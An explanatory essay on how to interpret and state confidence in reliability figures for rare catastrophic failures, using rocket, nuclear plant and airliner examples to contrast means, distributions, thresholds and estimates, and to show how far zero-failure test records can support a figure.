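# How to state confidence in reliability figures for rare catastrophic failures

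## What a reliability figure says

A reliability figure measures how likely a system is to fail, or how often it fails. For common failures, people get the figure by counting. Failures such as the loss of a spacecraft's crew, the melting of a reactor core or a catastrophe caused by an AI system have happened rarely or never, so engineers have to estimate the figure from the records of parts, from models and from judgement. Regulators and space agencies then set limits on the result. Readers need to know how sure the engineers are of their estimate, and whether the figure already includes their uncertainty or a second number has to be given for it.

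Suppose two rockets are each rated as having a 1 in 100 chance of failure per flight. The old rocket has flown thousands of times and failed on about 1 flight in 100. The new rocket has never flown. Its engineers think there is a 10% chance that the design has a hidden fault that would make it fail on 1 flight in 10. If there is no such fault, they expect no failures. Combining these estimates also gives a 1 in 100 chance of failure.

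Somebody about to board the next flight might think "1 in 100" means the same thing for both, but somebody who has to insure the next fifty flights might not. Whether it does depends on what kind of quantity the number is, and people mix up the words for that (probability, rate, frequency, confidence) even in official briefings.

### Per flight, per hour, per lifetime

The failure probability of a system is the chance that it fails on one use, such as one flight, one demand on a standby generator, or one run of a program. Its long-run value is the share of uses that would fail if use continued indefinitely under the same conditions, and that value may be unknown. A failure rate is the expected number of failures per unit of time, such as per flight hour or per reactor-year (one reactor running for one year). Reliability over a mission is the chance of completing the mission without a failure.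 If the failure rate λ is constant, reliability over a time t is e^(−λt), and the chance of failing is 1 − e^(−λt), which is close to λt when λt is small.

All of these need an exposure unit, the amount of use that the number covers. NRC's *Uncertainty and Uncertainties*, a set of lecture slides from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, has real figures of both sorts from American nuclear plants. Emergency diesel generators, which supply power when the grid fails, failed 214 times in 75,452 trials, or about once in 353 demands. Service water pumps failed twice in 16,292,670 hours, or about once in 8 million hours. The pump figure sounds negligible. But a pump that runs without a break gets through 8,760 hours a year, and a plant may have several pumps and run for decades. If the rate stays constant and the pumps fail independently, the same record gives all of these:

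| Exposure | Chance of at least one failure |
|---|---|
| One pump, one hour | about 1 in 8 million |
| One pump, one year | about 1 in 930 |
| One pump, 40 years | about 1 in 24 |
| Four pumps, 40 years | about 1 in 6 |

Nothing about the pumps changes from the top row to the bottom. (The rate itself rests on two failures, so it is shaky to begin with.)

The risk of failure isn't always the same from one hour to the next either. The same slides give 48 failures in 437,647 hours for standby pumps in their first hour of operation, and 225 in 59,582,350 hours for pumps that normally run. The hourly failure rate is about 29 times higher for the standby pumps. These are different groups of pumps, so start-up may not explain the whole gap, but applying the running-pump rate to a standby pump's first hour would greatly underestimate the risk.

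Spaceflight has the same problem when a mission combines short, violent phases with long, quiet ones. In 2010 NASA set limits on the risk of "loss of crew" for the private craft that would carry astronauts to the International Space Station. Spaceflight Now reported them as 1 in 1,000 for launch, 1 in 1,000 for re-entry and 1 in 270 for a whole 210-day mission. Subtracting the launch and re-entry risks from the total leaves about 1 in 590 for the months in orbit, nearly half of the total. That averages about 1 in 123,000 per day, which is tiny compared with the risk of a launch lasting minutes. The 1 in 270 figure depends on the length of stay as well as the craft, since a craft exactly at these limits would have a risk of about 1 in 490 if it stayed up for only a week.

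NASA kept separate limits for the phases on purpose. Ed Mango, who ran its commercial crew programme, explained in an interview that Boing Boing (2011) excerpted that NASA did not want companies to make up for weak protection on the way down with a very good ascent. (He gave the limits as 1 in 500 per phase, not 1 in 1,000. Figures like these drift.)

A reliability figure needs a definition of the event as well as the exposure. 1517's *1 in 30 artemis greatness and risk*, an essay defending the risks of the Moon programme, explains loss of crew as everyone on board dying. SpaceNews defines it as the death or permanent disability of one or more people. That definition covers more outcomes, so the same limit of 1 in 270 is stricter under it.

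### Frequency and degree of belief

For the old rocket, 1 in 100 is a frequency measured by counting flights, but for the new rocket it is a degree of belief. The new rocket will fail either about 1 time in 10 or not at all, so its observed failure rate will not settle at 1 in 100 however many times it flies.

*On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981) bases its account of risk on this distinction. Statisticians had argued for two centuries over whether probability is a fact about repeated experiments or a state of mind. Kaplan and Garrick thought that both camps were right but were using one word for two ideas. They used "frequency" for the result of repeated trials, including imagined ones, and "probability" for a numerical measure of what somebody knows. To give probability a precise meaning, they defined 0.632 as how confident you would be of drawing 632 or lower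 from a basket of mixed coupons numbered 1 to 1,000. Someone who gives a horse a 0.632 probability of winning tomorrow is then telling you exactly how confident they are, even though the race will happen only once.

Frequency and belief are easily confused, as coverage of a NASA briefing in March 2026 shows. Reporters pressed officials for the risk of Artemis II, a crewed flight around the Moon on a rocket that had flown once. John Honeycutt, who chaired the mission management team, replied with a frequency, saying that historically one in two new rockets has succeeded. He then gave his belief about this rocket: "I think we're in a much better position than that." Scientific American's *NASA says teams are ‘go’ for fresh Artemis II moon launch attempt* reported both remarks, but put the flight's chance of going exactly to plan, based on the data, at just a little better than a coin toss.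 That treats the frequency for new rockets in general as the estimate for this one.

Honeycutt's own range was wider, from 1 in 2 to the 1 in 50 that a regularly flying programme might expect on its second or third launch, according to Wall (2026) in *How risky is the Artemis 2 astronaut launch to the moon?*. Those are chances of the mission going wrong, which the crew could survive. NASA gave no figure for loss of crew, although before the uncrewed Artemis I it had put the chance of losing the Orion capsule at 1 in 125, according to Wattles in *Unanimous vote in risk assessment clears way for 4 astronauts to launch*. Honeycutt said of such numbers, "I'm not sure we understand what they mean." That is a fair complaint when nobody has stated what kind of figure is being given, but it is a weaker reason for giving none, since a degree of belief doesn't need a long flight record.

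Engineers make a related distinction between aleatory and epistemic uncertainty. Aleatory uncertainty is chance variation that would remain even if someone knew the failure probability exactly. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, so evidence could reduce it. In the NRC slides, the number of times a safety relief valve will work before it fails is aleatory, and the true value of the valve's failure rate is epistemic. Nearly all the uncertainty about the old rocket's flight tomorrow is aleatory. Much of the uncertainty about the new rocket's flight is epistemic, because it depends on a single fact about the design that a few dozen test flights would largely settle.

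The line between aleatory and epistemic uncertainty depends on the question, though. Whether a crack spreads through a weld depends on conditions such as the copper content of the metal and the shape of the flaw. These vary by chance among welds picked at random, but in principle somebody could measure them for a particular weld. The slides acknowledge that on a strictly subjective view all uncertainty is epistemic and the aleatory part is a modelling device. They defend the split as useful in practice but concede that the terminology remains "a source of angst". Decades before the slides, *Formalisms for handling phenomenological uncertainties* was published in the journal *Nuclear Technology* in the hope of getting the field to use "probability", "frequency" and "variability" consistently.

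### Probability of frequency

Kaplan and Garrick combined the two ideas in what they called "probability of frequency". If a coin may be unfair, the probability of heads on the next toss is still a single number. But the share of heads in the next 10,000 tosses is not yet known, so it should be described by a curve that spreads probability over all possible shares.

The single number follows from the curve. Write φ for the unknown frequency and p(φ) for the curve. Then

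P(heads on the next toss) = ∫ φ p(φ) dφ, with φ running from 0 to 1.

The figure is the average of the possible frequencies, each weighted by its probability. Many different probability curves have the same average, so someone who has only the figure cannot tell which curve it came from.

The device also deals with a question analysts face whenever they present a risk figure, which is how confident they are in it. Kaplan and Garrick observed that if the figure is already a degree of belief, the question becomes "How confident are you in your state of confidence?", which seems to have no answer. But they thought the worry behind it was sensible. If someone took the risky course of action over and over and counted the disasters, the count would give a frequency. That frequency is unknown, and people can have a degree of confidence about an unknown frequency. An analyst can therefore say how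 sure she is that the new rocket fails on less than 1 flight in 20, just as she can say how sure she is that it will rain.

The nuclear industry adopted this approach. NRC's slides describe it as the convention in risk analysis for power plants, particularly for the frequency of damage to the reactor core. Kaplan and Garrick held that two rational people with identical evidence must arrive at identical curves, which would make the result objective in a sense. That is easy to accept for the old rocket, because thousands of flights outweigh anyone's prior opinion. For the new rocket, the 10% is the engineers' judgement, with no flight record to correct it, and a second team could look at the same drawings and say 3% or 30% without making an identifiable mistake.

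### Means, medians, percentiles and bounds

The curve over an unknown failure probability is a second-order distribution. Its mean is the weighted average in the formula above. This equals the predictive failure probability, which is the chance of failure on the next use after averaging over the uncertainty about the failure probability. The unknown value is equally likely to lie above or below the median, which is the 50th percentile. Someone who accepts the distribution is 95% sure that the value lies below the 95th percentile.

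For the old rocket, the distribution is a narrow peak around 1 in 100, so the mean, median and 95th percentile nearly coincide. For the new rocket, nine-tenths of the weight is at zero and one-tenth is at 1 in 10, so the median is zero and the 95th percentile is 1 in 10. The new rocket's distribution has no weight at the stated figure of 1 in 100.

Real assessments usually fall between these extremes, with a long tail towards high values, so the choice between mean and median can decide whether a design passes. Suppose analysts put a spacecraft's median chance of losing its crew at 1 in 1,000, with the 5th and 95th percentiles a factor of 10 to either side, and use the lognormal curve common in such work (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale). The mean is then about 1 in 375. If the range widens to a factor of 15, the mean rises to about 1 in 258, although the median stays the same. NASA (2010)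 set the limit on the mean in its certification requirements for commercial crew craft, which say that the loss-of-crew distribution "shall have a mean value no greater than 1 in 270" (quoted in 1517). The spacecraft with the wider range would miss that limit only because its engineers know less about it.

Two other kinds of range often accompany these figures, and they look alike. A 95% upper confidence bound is set so that, if the failure probability were any higher, a record at least as good as the one observed would occur less than 5% of the time. The bound describes how the test behaves, and it does not mean there is a 95% probability that the unknown value lies below it.

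A 95% credible interval is a range that has a 95% probability of containing the unknown failure probability, given the data and a starting distribution. People who start from different distributions can get different intervals from the same data.

The word "confident" is used for both kinds of statement. When Kaplan and Garrick write of being 90% confident that a frequency is no larger than some value, they mean that the value is the 90th percentile of their curve, so they are stating a credible bound.

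### Estimates and requirements

An estimate is somebody's judgement of the failure probability. A requirement, or threshold, is the highest failure probability somebody has decided to accept. Both are written as "1 in so many", often in the same sentence, but evidence changes only the estimate.

NASA's commercial crew programme, which had a requirement of 1 in 270, illustrates the difference between a requirement and an estimate. In May 2017, according to SpaceNews, NASA's Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel found that Boeing and SpaceX might both be unable to meet the requirement. Three years later, days before SpaceX's first crewed flight, programme manager Kathy Lueders said that "we are meeting our 1-in-270 requirement". SpaceNews attributed the progress partly to operational controls and partly to work on spacecraft design and modelling, especially for strikes by micrometeoroids and orbital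 debris. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from changes to the analysis rather than the vehicle. SpaceNews also compared the 1-in-270 requirement with a "1-in-90 value" for the end of the Space Shuttle programme, which appears to be an estimate for a vehicle as flown. Comparing a requirement for one craft with an estimate for another does not by itself show which is safer.

A threshold and an estimate were confused again in March 2026, when NASA's inspector general reported on the Artemis Moon landers. The report, as quoted by 1517, gives NASA's loss-of-crew "threshold" as 1 in 40 for lunar operations and 1 in 30 for the missions overall, and Spaceflight Now's *NASA inspector general assesses agency’s management of moon lander risk* also calls these established thresholds. Wall wrote that the inspector general had "estimated" a 1-in-30 risk, then called the same number a threshold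 in the next paragraph. NASA had stated how much risk it would tolerate, and the landers could turn out better or worse than that. A reader who remembers the word "estimated" would instead believe that someone had assessed the landers and found that they would kill a crew about once in thirty missions.

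## When one number already includes the doubt, and when it does not

A passenger who will board one flight and never fly again has no use for the difference between the two rockets. With the new rocket, the 10% chance of a fault that causes 1 failure in 10 flights gives the same risk as the old one:

0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01.

The 1% already includes the engineers' doubt about the fault. They could tell the passenger more about the fault and how they came to suspect it, but as long as the risk still averages 1%, the passenger has no reason to be more or less willing to board this rocket than the old one.

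The predictive failure probability (the mean of the second-order distribution) is enough for a decision about a single use, but not for decisions about fifty flights, a pair of backup units, or whether to keep flying after a crash.

### The case for a single number

In the 1980s, artificial intelligence researchers wanted programs that could reason from uncertain facts. Many of them thought an ordinary probability could not express ignorance, so they invented other systems to replace or supplement it. Cheeseman (1985) argued in *In Defense of Probability* that these systems were unnecessary. One complaint was that a single number doesn't show how accurately anybody knows it. Cheeseman answered that the best decision is the same whether you use the number or the whole distribution, much as a physicist can replace a complicated body with a point mass at its centre of gravity.

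Your probability for an event has to be the mean of the values you think it might have. Otherwise, as Kyburg (2013) pointed out in *Higher Order Probabilities*, a cunning bettor could exploit the difference and take money from you. In his example, you bet that the tenth toss of a possibly loaded die will be a two. The payout depends on that toss, not on the long-run share of twos, so your beliefs about the loading matter only through what they imply for it. Kyburg concluded that second-order probabilities add nothing conceptually. He would instead use a joint distribution, which gives a probability to every combination of loading and outcome.

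Pearl (2013), in *Do We Need Higher-Order Probabilities and, If So, What Do They Mean?*, went further. (Both papers date from the 1980s, and 2013 is the year of the online copies.) Pearl imagined a coin from a gambler's basement, with an 80% chance of being fair, a 10% chance of landing heads 60% of the time and a 10% chance of landing heads 40% of the time. Anyone forced to bet on the next toss should treat the coin as fair, yet people feel less sure of that 50% than they would for a coin out of their own pocket. Pearl thought this feeling consists of knowing about reasonably likely contingencies that would change their estimate if true. But the model that produced the 50% already includes those contingencies, so an analyst can calculate the spread from it (a standard deviation of about 4.5 percentage points here) without any special notation. *The Random Conditional Distribution for Higher-Order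 Probabilistic Inference* (2019) similarly holds that higher-order probabilities exist but derive entirely from the original model.

For the new rocket, the contingency is the hidden fault. Finding out about it would move the risk to 0 or to 10%.

Pearl did not count consequences of the event as contingencies. If a hidden bell rings whenever the coin lands heads, anyone who hears it knows the result, but knowing that the bell exists is no reason to doubt the 50% probability of heads.

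The decision analyst Ronald Howard reached the same answer for a single use while writing about nuclear plants in *Uncertainty about Probability* (1988). He asked readers to imagine a "definitive number", the number you would adopt as your probability if you knew it. If you don't know it and can't learn more, consistency requires you to use the mean of your distribution for it. Howard noted that people sometimes suggest the median instead. The new rocket's median is zero, so a passenger who used it would believe the flight had no risk.

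All of this assumes that people can express their doubt as a precise probability, which some theorists dispute.

### Fifty flights instead of one

Myers (1993), in *The Need for Second-order Probability Distributions Under Repeated Trials with Nonlinear Utilities*, quoted Cheeseman and Kyburg and replied that they were right only under some conditions. Myers imagined a language program that applies a rule 100 times, gaining a point for each success and losing one for each failure. One set of rules succeeds half the time. Another has a success rate of either 75% or 25%, which are equally likely, and nobody knows which it is. Both sets have a mean success rate of 50% and an expected score of zero. In 10,000 simulated runs of each, the first set's scores clustered around zero, while the second set's clustered around +50 and −50.

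The two heaps appear because the unknown success rate is the same for the whole run. Myers pictured a cave full of urns, where someone draws balls for you out of sight. If they fetch a different urn for every ball, the results look exactly like those of a known 50% chance. If they pick one urn at the start and keep it, you get the two heaps. Myers rejected the first picture as an account of probability because the chances would keep changing without our knowing, but it is an ordinary description of equipment. Fifty flights on fifty unrelated new designs, each with a separate 10% chance of having a fault, carry the same risk as fifty flights of the old rocket, but fifty flights on one new design do not.

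Suppose the operator flies fifty times whatever happens, and the flights are independent once the failure probability is fixed. For the old rocket the chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.99^50. For the new one it is 0.1 × (1 − 0.9^50), because failures can happen only if the fault is there. The chances of several failures follow in the same way:

| Over 50 flights | Old rocket | New rocket |
|---|---|---|
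| Expected number of failures | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| At least one failure | 39.5% | 9.9% |
| At least two | 8.9% | 9.7% |
| At least three | 1.4% | 8.9% |
| At least five | 0.015% | 5.7% |

If each failure adds the same amount to the total cost, only the top row matters and Cheeseman's claim holds. An insurer with large reserves could charge the same premium for both rockets. A small insurer that could pay for two lost rockets but would go bankrupt at the third should charge more for the new one, or refuse to insure it. But if a single failure would end the whole programme, its managers should prefer the new rocket by a wide margin.

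Myers argued that one number fails when utility (how good or bad the outcome is for the person deciding) doesn't rise in a straight line with the score. His extreme case was a catastrophic outcome, a cliff you may be unable to climb back up. He found that people who start safely above the cliff tend to do better with a known probability, while people already below it tend to do better with an uncertain one because they have nothing to lose. He called these tendencies, not rules. The table supports his caution, because people with one rocket to lose and people with three are both above the cliff but should choose differently.

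I don't think this refutes Kyburg. His joint distribution would cover the fault and all fifty flights, so it would give every row of the table. The mistake is to reduce that distribution to 1% before calculating the fifty flights. This is still a serious problem in practice, because the reader of a published "1 in 100" usually gets the 1% without the joint distribution. Howard showed that if q is the unknown failure probability, the probability of a given number of failures in n uses depends on the first n moments of q's distribution, which are the averages of q, q², q³ and so on up to qⁿ. The 1% is only the first of these, which is enough for one flight but not for fifty.

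### Why doubt lowers the risk of a first failure

The new rocket's advantage in the second row of the table is an example of a general result. Strigini and Wright (2014) proved in *Bounds on survival probability given mean probability of failure per demand* that treating the mean as the true value never understates the chance of at least one failure, and usually overstates it.

Let m be the mean of q and let t be the number of uses. If q were known, the chance of no failures would be (1 − q)^t. Plotted against q, that curve is convex (it bends upwards), so it never drops below the straight line that touches it at q = m:

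(1 − q)^t ≥ (1 − m)^t − t(1 − m)^(t−1) × (q − m).

Now average both sides over the distribution of q. The average of q − m is zero, so the last term disappears, leaving

E[(1 − q)^t] ≥ (1 − m)^t,

where E means the average. This is a case of Jensen's inequality, which says that the average of a convex function is at least the function of the average. The left side is the actual chance of getting through all t uses. The right side is what you get by pretending that m is the true failure probability. This is Strigini and Wright's Theorem 1.

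Their Theorem 2 gives an upper limit of 1 − m on the chance of no failures, since (1 − q)^t is never more than 1 − q. A system reaches that limit if, with probability m, it fails on every use, and otherwise it never fails.

With a mean of 1%, the chance of at least one failure in fifty flights can therefore be anywhere from 1% to 39.5%. For the new rocket, it is 9.9%. The upper limit is useful to a regulator. NASA's requirement of 1 in 270 for commercial crew craft applies to the mean, so a craft that just meets it has at most a 4.4% chance of losing a crew in twelve missions, whatever the shape of the distribution, provided the craft and the missions stay the same. Strigini and Wright proved that, for a constant failure rate, putting the mean rate into e^(−λt) likewise never overestimates the chance of operating without failure.

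The mean can also rank two systems in the wrong order. In an example from Strigini and Wright, one system has a mean failure probability of 1 in 10,000, with almost no doubt about that figure, and about a 90.5% chance of surviving 1,000 demands. The other has a mean of 1 in 100 but is close to the extreme case in Theorem 2, so it almost certainly either never fails or fails at once. It has a nearly 99% chance of surviving the same 1,000 demands. The second system is therefore almost 10 times less likely to fail during its life, even though its mean failure probability per demand is 100 times higher.

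Less extreme curves can cross too. Strigini and Wright compared a broad distribution with a mean of 10% and a narrow one with a mean of 5%, and beyond 32 demands the system with the 10% mean was more likely to have survived. Their rough rule is that the system with the lower mean is certain to be safer only while the number of demands is below the ratio of the two means. If one mean is 20 times the other, you can rank the systems by their means for about 20 demands, and after that you need the distributions.

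Strigini and Wright call this advantage of uncertainty paradoxical because engineers and regulators generally work hard to get rid of uncertainty. If a manufacturer and a regulator agree on a mean, and the regulator then insists on wider error bars to be safe, the forecast for the system's lifetime becomes more optimistic. By the same logic, an expert who is right about the mean but overconfident about the range errs on the side of caution. Strigini and Wright found the opposite advice in a handbook for nuclear risk analysts, which describes a larger variance as conservative. When they discussed their results informally with lay people, reliability experts and psychologists, several found the implications surprising and in some cases intuitively wrong.

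They even offered a partial defence, which they labelled speculative, of the managers of the Ariane 5 rocket. A design fault made its first launch certain to fail, and critics blamed the managers for missing the fault. But a development process that usually produces a sound design and occasionally a hopeless one can give a better chance of an accident-free life than one that reliably produces mediocre designs. That one failure, though certain, doesn't show which kind of process the managers were running.

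I would be wary of taking much comfort from this, partly because the theorems compare distributions with the same mean, and new doubts usually change the mean. Widening the range around a fixed median, as in the earlier spacecraft example, raises it.

The long-run advantage also depends heavily on how much probability is given to failure rates near zero. Suppose the new rocket without its fault fails on 1 flight in 200 instead of never. The risk for one flight rises only from 1% to 1.45%, but the chance of at least one failure in fifty flights triples, from 9.9% to about 30%. It is easier to believe that simple software will never fail, since it could be free of design faults, than to believe the same of hardware, which breaks. Strigini and Wright accept the idea for software but call it implausible for hardware.

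They also expect many decision-makers to reject a system with a very broad distribution even when its lifetime risk is acceptable. In their example, there is a 1% chance that the true probability of an accident is 50 times the agreed target. Part of that reluctance may be fear of looking foolish afterwards. But when a design is innovative, a broad distribution can also mean that nobody can justify the distribution's details, and then nobody can justify the calculated advantage either.

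### Backup units with the same hidden fault

Doubt about the failure rate of backup units usually raises the chance that they all fail together. Suppose a safety system has two standby units, either of which can do the job alone. Each fails on 1 demand in 100, the engineers know this figure well, and the units fail independently. Both then fail together on 1 demand in 10,000.

Now give the units the new rocket's kind of doubt. There is a 10% chance that their common design has a fault that makes each of them fail on 1 demand in 10, and otherwise they never fail. The risk for either unit on its own is still 1%. The chance that both fail is

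0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001,

or 1 in 1,000, which is ten times higher. Nothing physical connects the two units, and even with the fault each one fails or works independently of the other. But if one has the fault, so does the other.

In general, if q is each unit's chance of failing and m is its mean, the chance that both fail is the average of q², which equals m² plus the variance of q. Multiplying the two means together leaves out the variance, which in this example is 0.0009, nine times as large as m². A third unit would lower the chance of total failure to 1 in a million for the known system, but only to 1 in 10,000 for the doubtful one. The doubt means that each extra unit cuts the risk by a factor of 10 instead of 100. Buying the second unit from a different maker could bring the chance of both failing back to 1 in 10,000, if its design has its own, unrelated 10% chance of a fault.

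The comparison also changes with repeated use. Over 50 demands, the known pair has a 0.5% chance of failing together at least once and the doubtful pair has a 4% chance. The known pair's risk keeps rising and, after about 1,050 demands, passes the doubtful pair's, which can't exceed 10%. Few people would accept a safety system with a 10% chance of failing during its life, so for most real systems the doubtful pair is riskier throughout. Strigini and Wright reached a similar conclusion in general terms. For two parallel units, their guarantee that using the means is pessimistic holds only when the chance of survival is below about 60%, so it is irrelevant for most applications.

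Systems that need every part to work can also be exceptions to the rule, though the error is usually smaller. Suppose a system needs two valves, one of which fails 10% of the time while the other never fails, and nobody knows which is which. The system fails 10% of the time, but an analyst who gives each valve the mean failure rate of 5% and treats their failures as independent gets 9.75%.

### After a failure or a run of successes

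The two rockets also differ in how much one failure changes their estimated risk. If the old rocket fails tomorrow, its risk for the next flight stays at about 1%, because one more failure among thousands of flights barely changes the rate. If the new rocket fails, the fault must be there, so the risk for the next flight rises to 10%.

The general formula uses the average of q², as the calculation for backup units does. After a failure on the first use, the risk on the next use is E[q²]/E[q], which equals m + variance/m, so the risk goes up unless the variance is zero. Howard pointed out that unless you are absolutely sure a coin is fair, seeing a head must make you expect heads more than before. He then applied the idea to nuclear plants and found that one failure in a group of plants with a low failure probability can significantly raise the probability for a second plant in the group.

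For example, suppose all the reactors of one design share an unknown accident rate. Its mean is 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year, and its distribution is the lognormal curve from the spacecraft example, with the 95th percentile ten times the median. An accident very early in the reactors' operating history would raise the mean rate about sevenfold, to roughly 1 in 1,400. Years of safe operation beforehand would narrow the distribution and make the increase smaller. The estimate would rise for the other reactors, even though they hadn't physically changed, because the accident would be evidence about the design they share. If the reactors had nothing in common, an accident at one would be no reason to raise the estimate for the others.

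Successes work in the other direction. A rocket with the fault gets through 20 flights with a probability of 0.9^20, or about 12%, so after 20 successes the chance that the new rocket has the fault is

(0.1 × 0.12) / (0.1 × 0.12 + 0.9), or about 1.3%.

The risk for the next flight is then about 0.13%, or 1 in 750. For the old rocket it is still 1%. Someone who had recorded only "1 in 100" for both could not tell which had improved. Strigini and Wright likewise observe that relying on the mean alone is cautious, but that no number of successful tests can then improve the prediction.

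Cheeseman had allowed for this in 1985. He described a black box that puts out digits and asked for the probability that the next one is a 7. The answer is 0.1 with no information, and it is still 0.1 after 10,000 digits in no noticeable order, with each digit appearing 1,000 times. At the start you expect further digits to change your estimate, but by the end you don't, because its standard deviation has shrunk to about 0.003. Cheeseman concluded that one number is enough if you can't get more evidence, and that otherwise you also need some measure of how informative that evidence is likely to be. So Cheeseman, to whom Myers was replying, had already conceded one of the main exceptions, although not the one about repeated use.

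The value of a test also depends on the distribution. Suppose an operator earns $1 million from a successful flight and loses $50 million from a failed one. For one flight of either rocket, the expected profit is 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 50, or $0.49 million, so the operator should fly. Suppose also that a perfectly reliable inspection can show whether the new rocket has the fault. If the rocket has the fault, flying would lose $4.1 million on average, so the operator would cancel the flight. If it doesn't have the fault, the flight earns the full $1 million. The expected profit with the inspection is therefore $0.9 million, and the operator should pay up to $410,000 for it. The same inspection of the old rocket is worth nothing, because there is no unknown fault to find.

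Howard proved that knowing the definitive number is never worth more than knowing in advance whether the event will happen. In this example, that limit is $500,000 for either rocket. An operator who has only the 1% figure can work out the limit but can't tell whether an inspection is worth $410,000 or nothing.

The rule for stopping also differs. With these costs, the operator should ground the new rocket after its first failure until somebody finds and fixes the fault, but should keep flying the old one. Being able to stop also reduces the expected number of failures, and does so much more when the risk is in doubt. Over fifty planned flights, either rocket would be expected to fail 0.5 times. If the operator grounds the rocket for good at its first failure, that number drops to 0.395 for the old rocket and 0.099 for the new one.

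### Decisions that need the distribution

The mean is enough for a decision about a single use with no chance to learn more first, and for a budget in which losses simply add up. For other decisions it is worth asking the analysts for something more specific:

- If the system will be used repeatedly, ask for the chance of at least one failure over the whole period, and for the chance of however many failures would be ruinous. The analysts should calculate both from the distribution.
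- If several units are in service, ask what they share. A common design, supplier, piece of software or maintenance crew could give them all the same unknown fault.
- If safety relies on backups, ask for the chance that all of them fail together, and check that nobody got it by multiplying the separate means.
- If further testing is possible, ask what the figure would become after a certain number of successes and after one failure. If no likely result would change the decision, the test isn't worth paying for.
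- If use might continue after a failure, ask now what the risk would be on the next use, and agree before the first use on the level at which everyone stops.

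## Estimating a failure probability from few or no failures

To answer questions like those, analysts need a distribution for the failure probability. They can get it largely from the system's record if it has failed many times. But if it has never failed, dividing failures by uses gives an estimate of zero, which hardly anybody would believe. Even the old rocket, which fails on 1 flight in 100, has a 37% chance of completing its next 100 flights without failing.

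A clean record is still evidence against high failure probabilities, and a short calculation shows how strong that evidence is.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system has worked n times in a row, and each use has the same unknown chance p of failing, whatever happened on the other uses. The chance of such a record is (1 − p)^n, which shrinks as p grows. The 95% upper confidence bound is the value of p at which it has shrunk to 5%:

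(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

After 100 successes the bound is 2.95%. For large n, the bound is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, so p is about 3/n. Similarly, after t hours without a failure, the bound on a constant failure rate is about 3/t per hour.

Solving for n instead gives the number of failure-free uses that a requirement calls for:

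n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p), rounded up.

For 99.9% reliability, p is 0.001 and n comes to 2,995. Other confidence levels need only a different number in place of 0.05.

| Reliability to show | 90% confidence | 95% confidence | 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 230 uses | 299 uses | 459 uses |
| 99.9% | 2,302 uses | 2,995 uses | 4,603 uses |
| 99.99% | 23,025 uses | 29,956 uses | 46,050 uses |

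Going from 90% to 99% confidence doubles the number of failure-free uses needed, but each extra nine of reliability multiplies it by ten. A failure during testing also increases the number of uses needed. With one failure in n uses, the 95% upper bound on the failure probability is about 4.74/n, so demonstrating 99.9% reliability would take roughly 4,740 uses.

### Three answers from 100 successes

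A Bayesian analyst starts with a prior, which is a distribution for the failure probability before the test, and updates it with the results. The beta distributions are a convenient family of priors. Beta(a, b) has a density proportional to q^(a−1) × (1 − q)^(b−1), where q is the failure probability. After k failures in n uses it becomes Beta(a + k, b + n − k), so a and b behave like failures and successes that the analyst had already counted. Its mean is

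(a + k) / (a + b + n).

The uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), treats every value of q as equally plausible. The Jeffreys prior, Beta(½, ½), puts more weight near 0 and 1. Both are common choices for people who want to assume as little as possible, and they lead to different results:

| After 100 successes | Mean | 95% limit |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform prior | 0.98% | 2.92% |
| Jeffreys prior | 0.50% | 1.90% |
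| Confidence bound (no prior) | none | 2.95% |

All of this arithmetic is correct. The 0.98% and the 0.50% are the chances of failure on use 101 that two people who started with different beliefs would assign. The 2.95% is an upper limit rather than an estimate, so it is useful to a regulator who wants to rule out very bad designs.

The uniform prior's limit nearly matches the confidence bound because its formula is the same with 101 in place of 100.

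The prior matters so much here because a clean record is little evidence for one low failure probability over another. A system that fails 1 time in 1,000 has a 90% chance of 100 straight successes, and one that fails 1 time in a million has a 99.99% chance. Because the record is almost equally likely either way, it barely changes the analyst's relative belief in the two.

The choice of prior matters much less after even a few failures. *How to handle extremely rare events in a meaningful way* (Ferson, 2023) compared four standard priors on 1,000 trials. With no failures, the posterior means of the failure probability ranged from 0 to 0.000998. With one failure, they ranged from 0.001 to 0.001996, so the highest was about twice the lowest. With ten failures, the uniform and Jeffreys means would differ by less than 5%.

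Ferson jokes that a Bayesian estimate for an event nobody has seen can be whatever you want. He prefers a "confidence box", which bounds the answer with a pair of distributions instead of describing it with a single curve. For 100 successes and no failures, the means of the two edges are 0 and 0.99%, and the 95th percentile of the upper edge is the familiar 2.95%. The box shows how little the record settles, but a passenger who needs one number still has to choose one within it.

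Both standard priors imply a 50% chance of failure on the first use, which is not what engineers believe about a machine they have designed. After 100 successful flights of the new rocket, its engineers' estimate for the next flight would be about 1 in 3.4 million, compared with 1 in 102 from the uniform prior. Nearly all of that difference comes from their assumption that a rocket without the fault never fails. If they assumed instead that such a rocket fails on 1 flight in 200, their estimate would stay at about 1 in 200 however many flights succeeded.

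### One in a billion per hour

Some requirements are far stricter than anything in the table above. The best known is the airliner requirement of fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion flight hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, did not think this unreasonable. A system that just meets it has about a 10% chance of failing at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and each aircraft has many such systems. But by the rule of three, showing by testing that a system meets the requirement would take 3 billion hours without a failure. That is about 342,000 years on one copy of the system, or 34 years on 10,000 copies.

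Lowering the standard of proof doesn't help much. Littlewood and Strigini asked how long a system should be expected to keep working after t₀ hours without a failure. They gave every failure rate λ equal weight beforehand, so the distribution after the test is t₀e^(−λt₀). Averaging e^(−λt), the chance of surviving another t hours, over that distribution gives

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

When t equals t₀, this probability is one half. A system that has run for a thousand hours without failure therefore has even odds of lasting another thousand, and it would need a billion hours of failure-free testing to have even odds of lasting another billion.

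A more confident prior gives a higher reliability estimate, but only because it assumes that confidence before the test. Littlewood and Strigini imagined an assessor who wants even odds that a system will run for a million hours without failure, after a failure-free test of only 1,000 hours. One prior that gives this result starts with a 45.8% chance of surviving the million hours, so the test raises the probability by only 4.2 percentage points.

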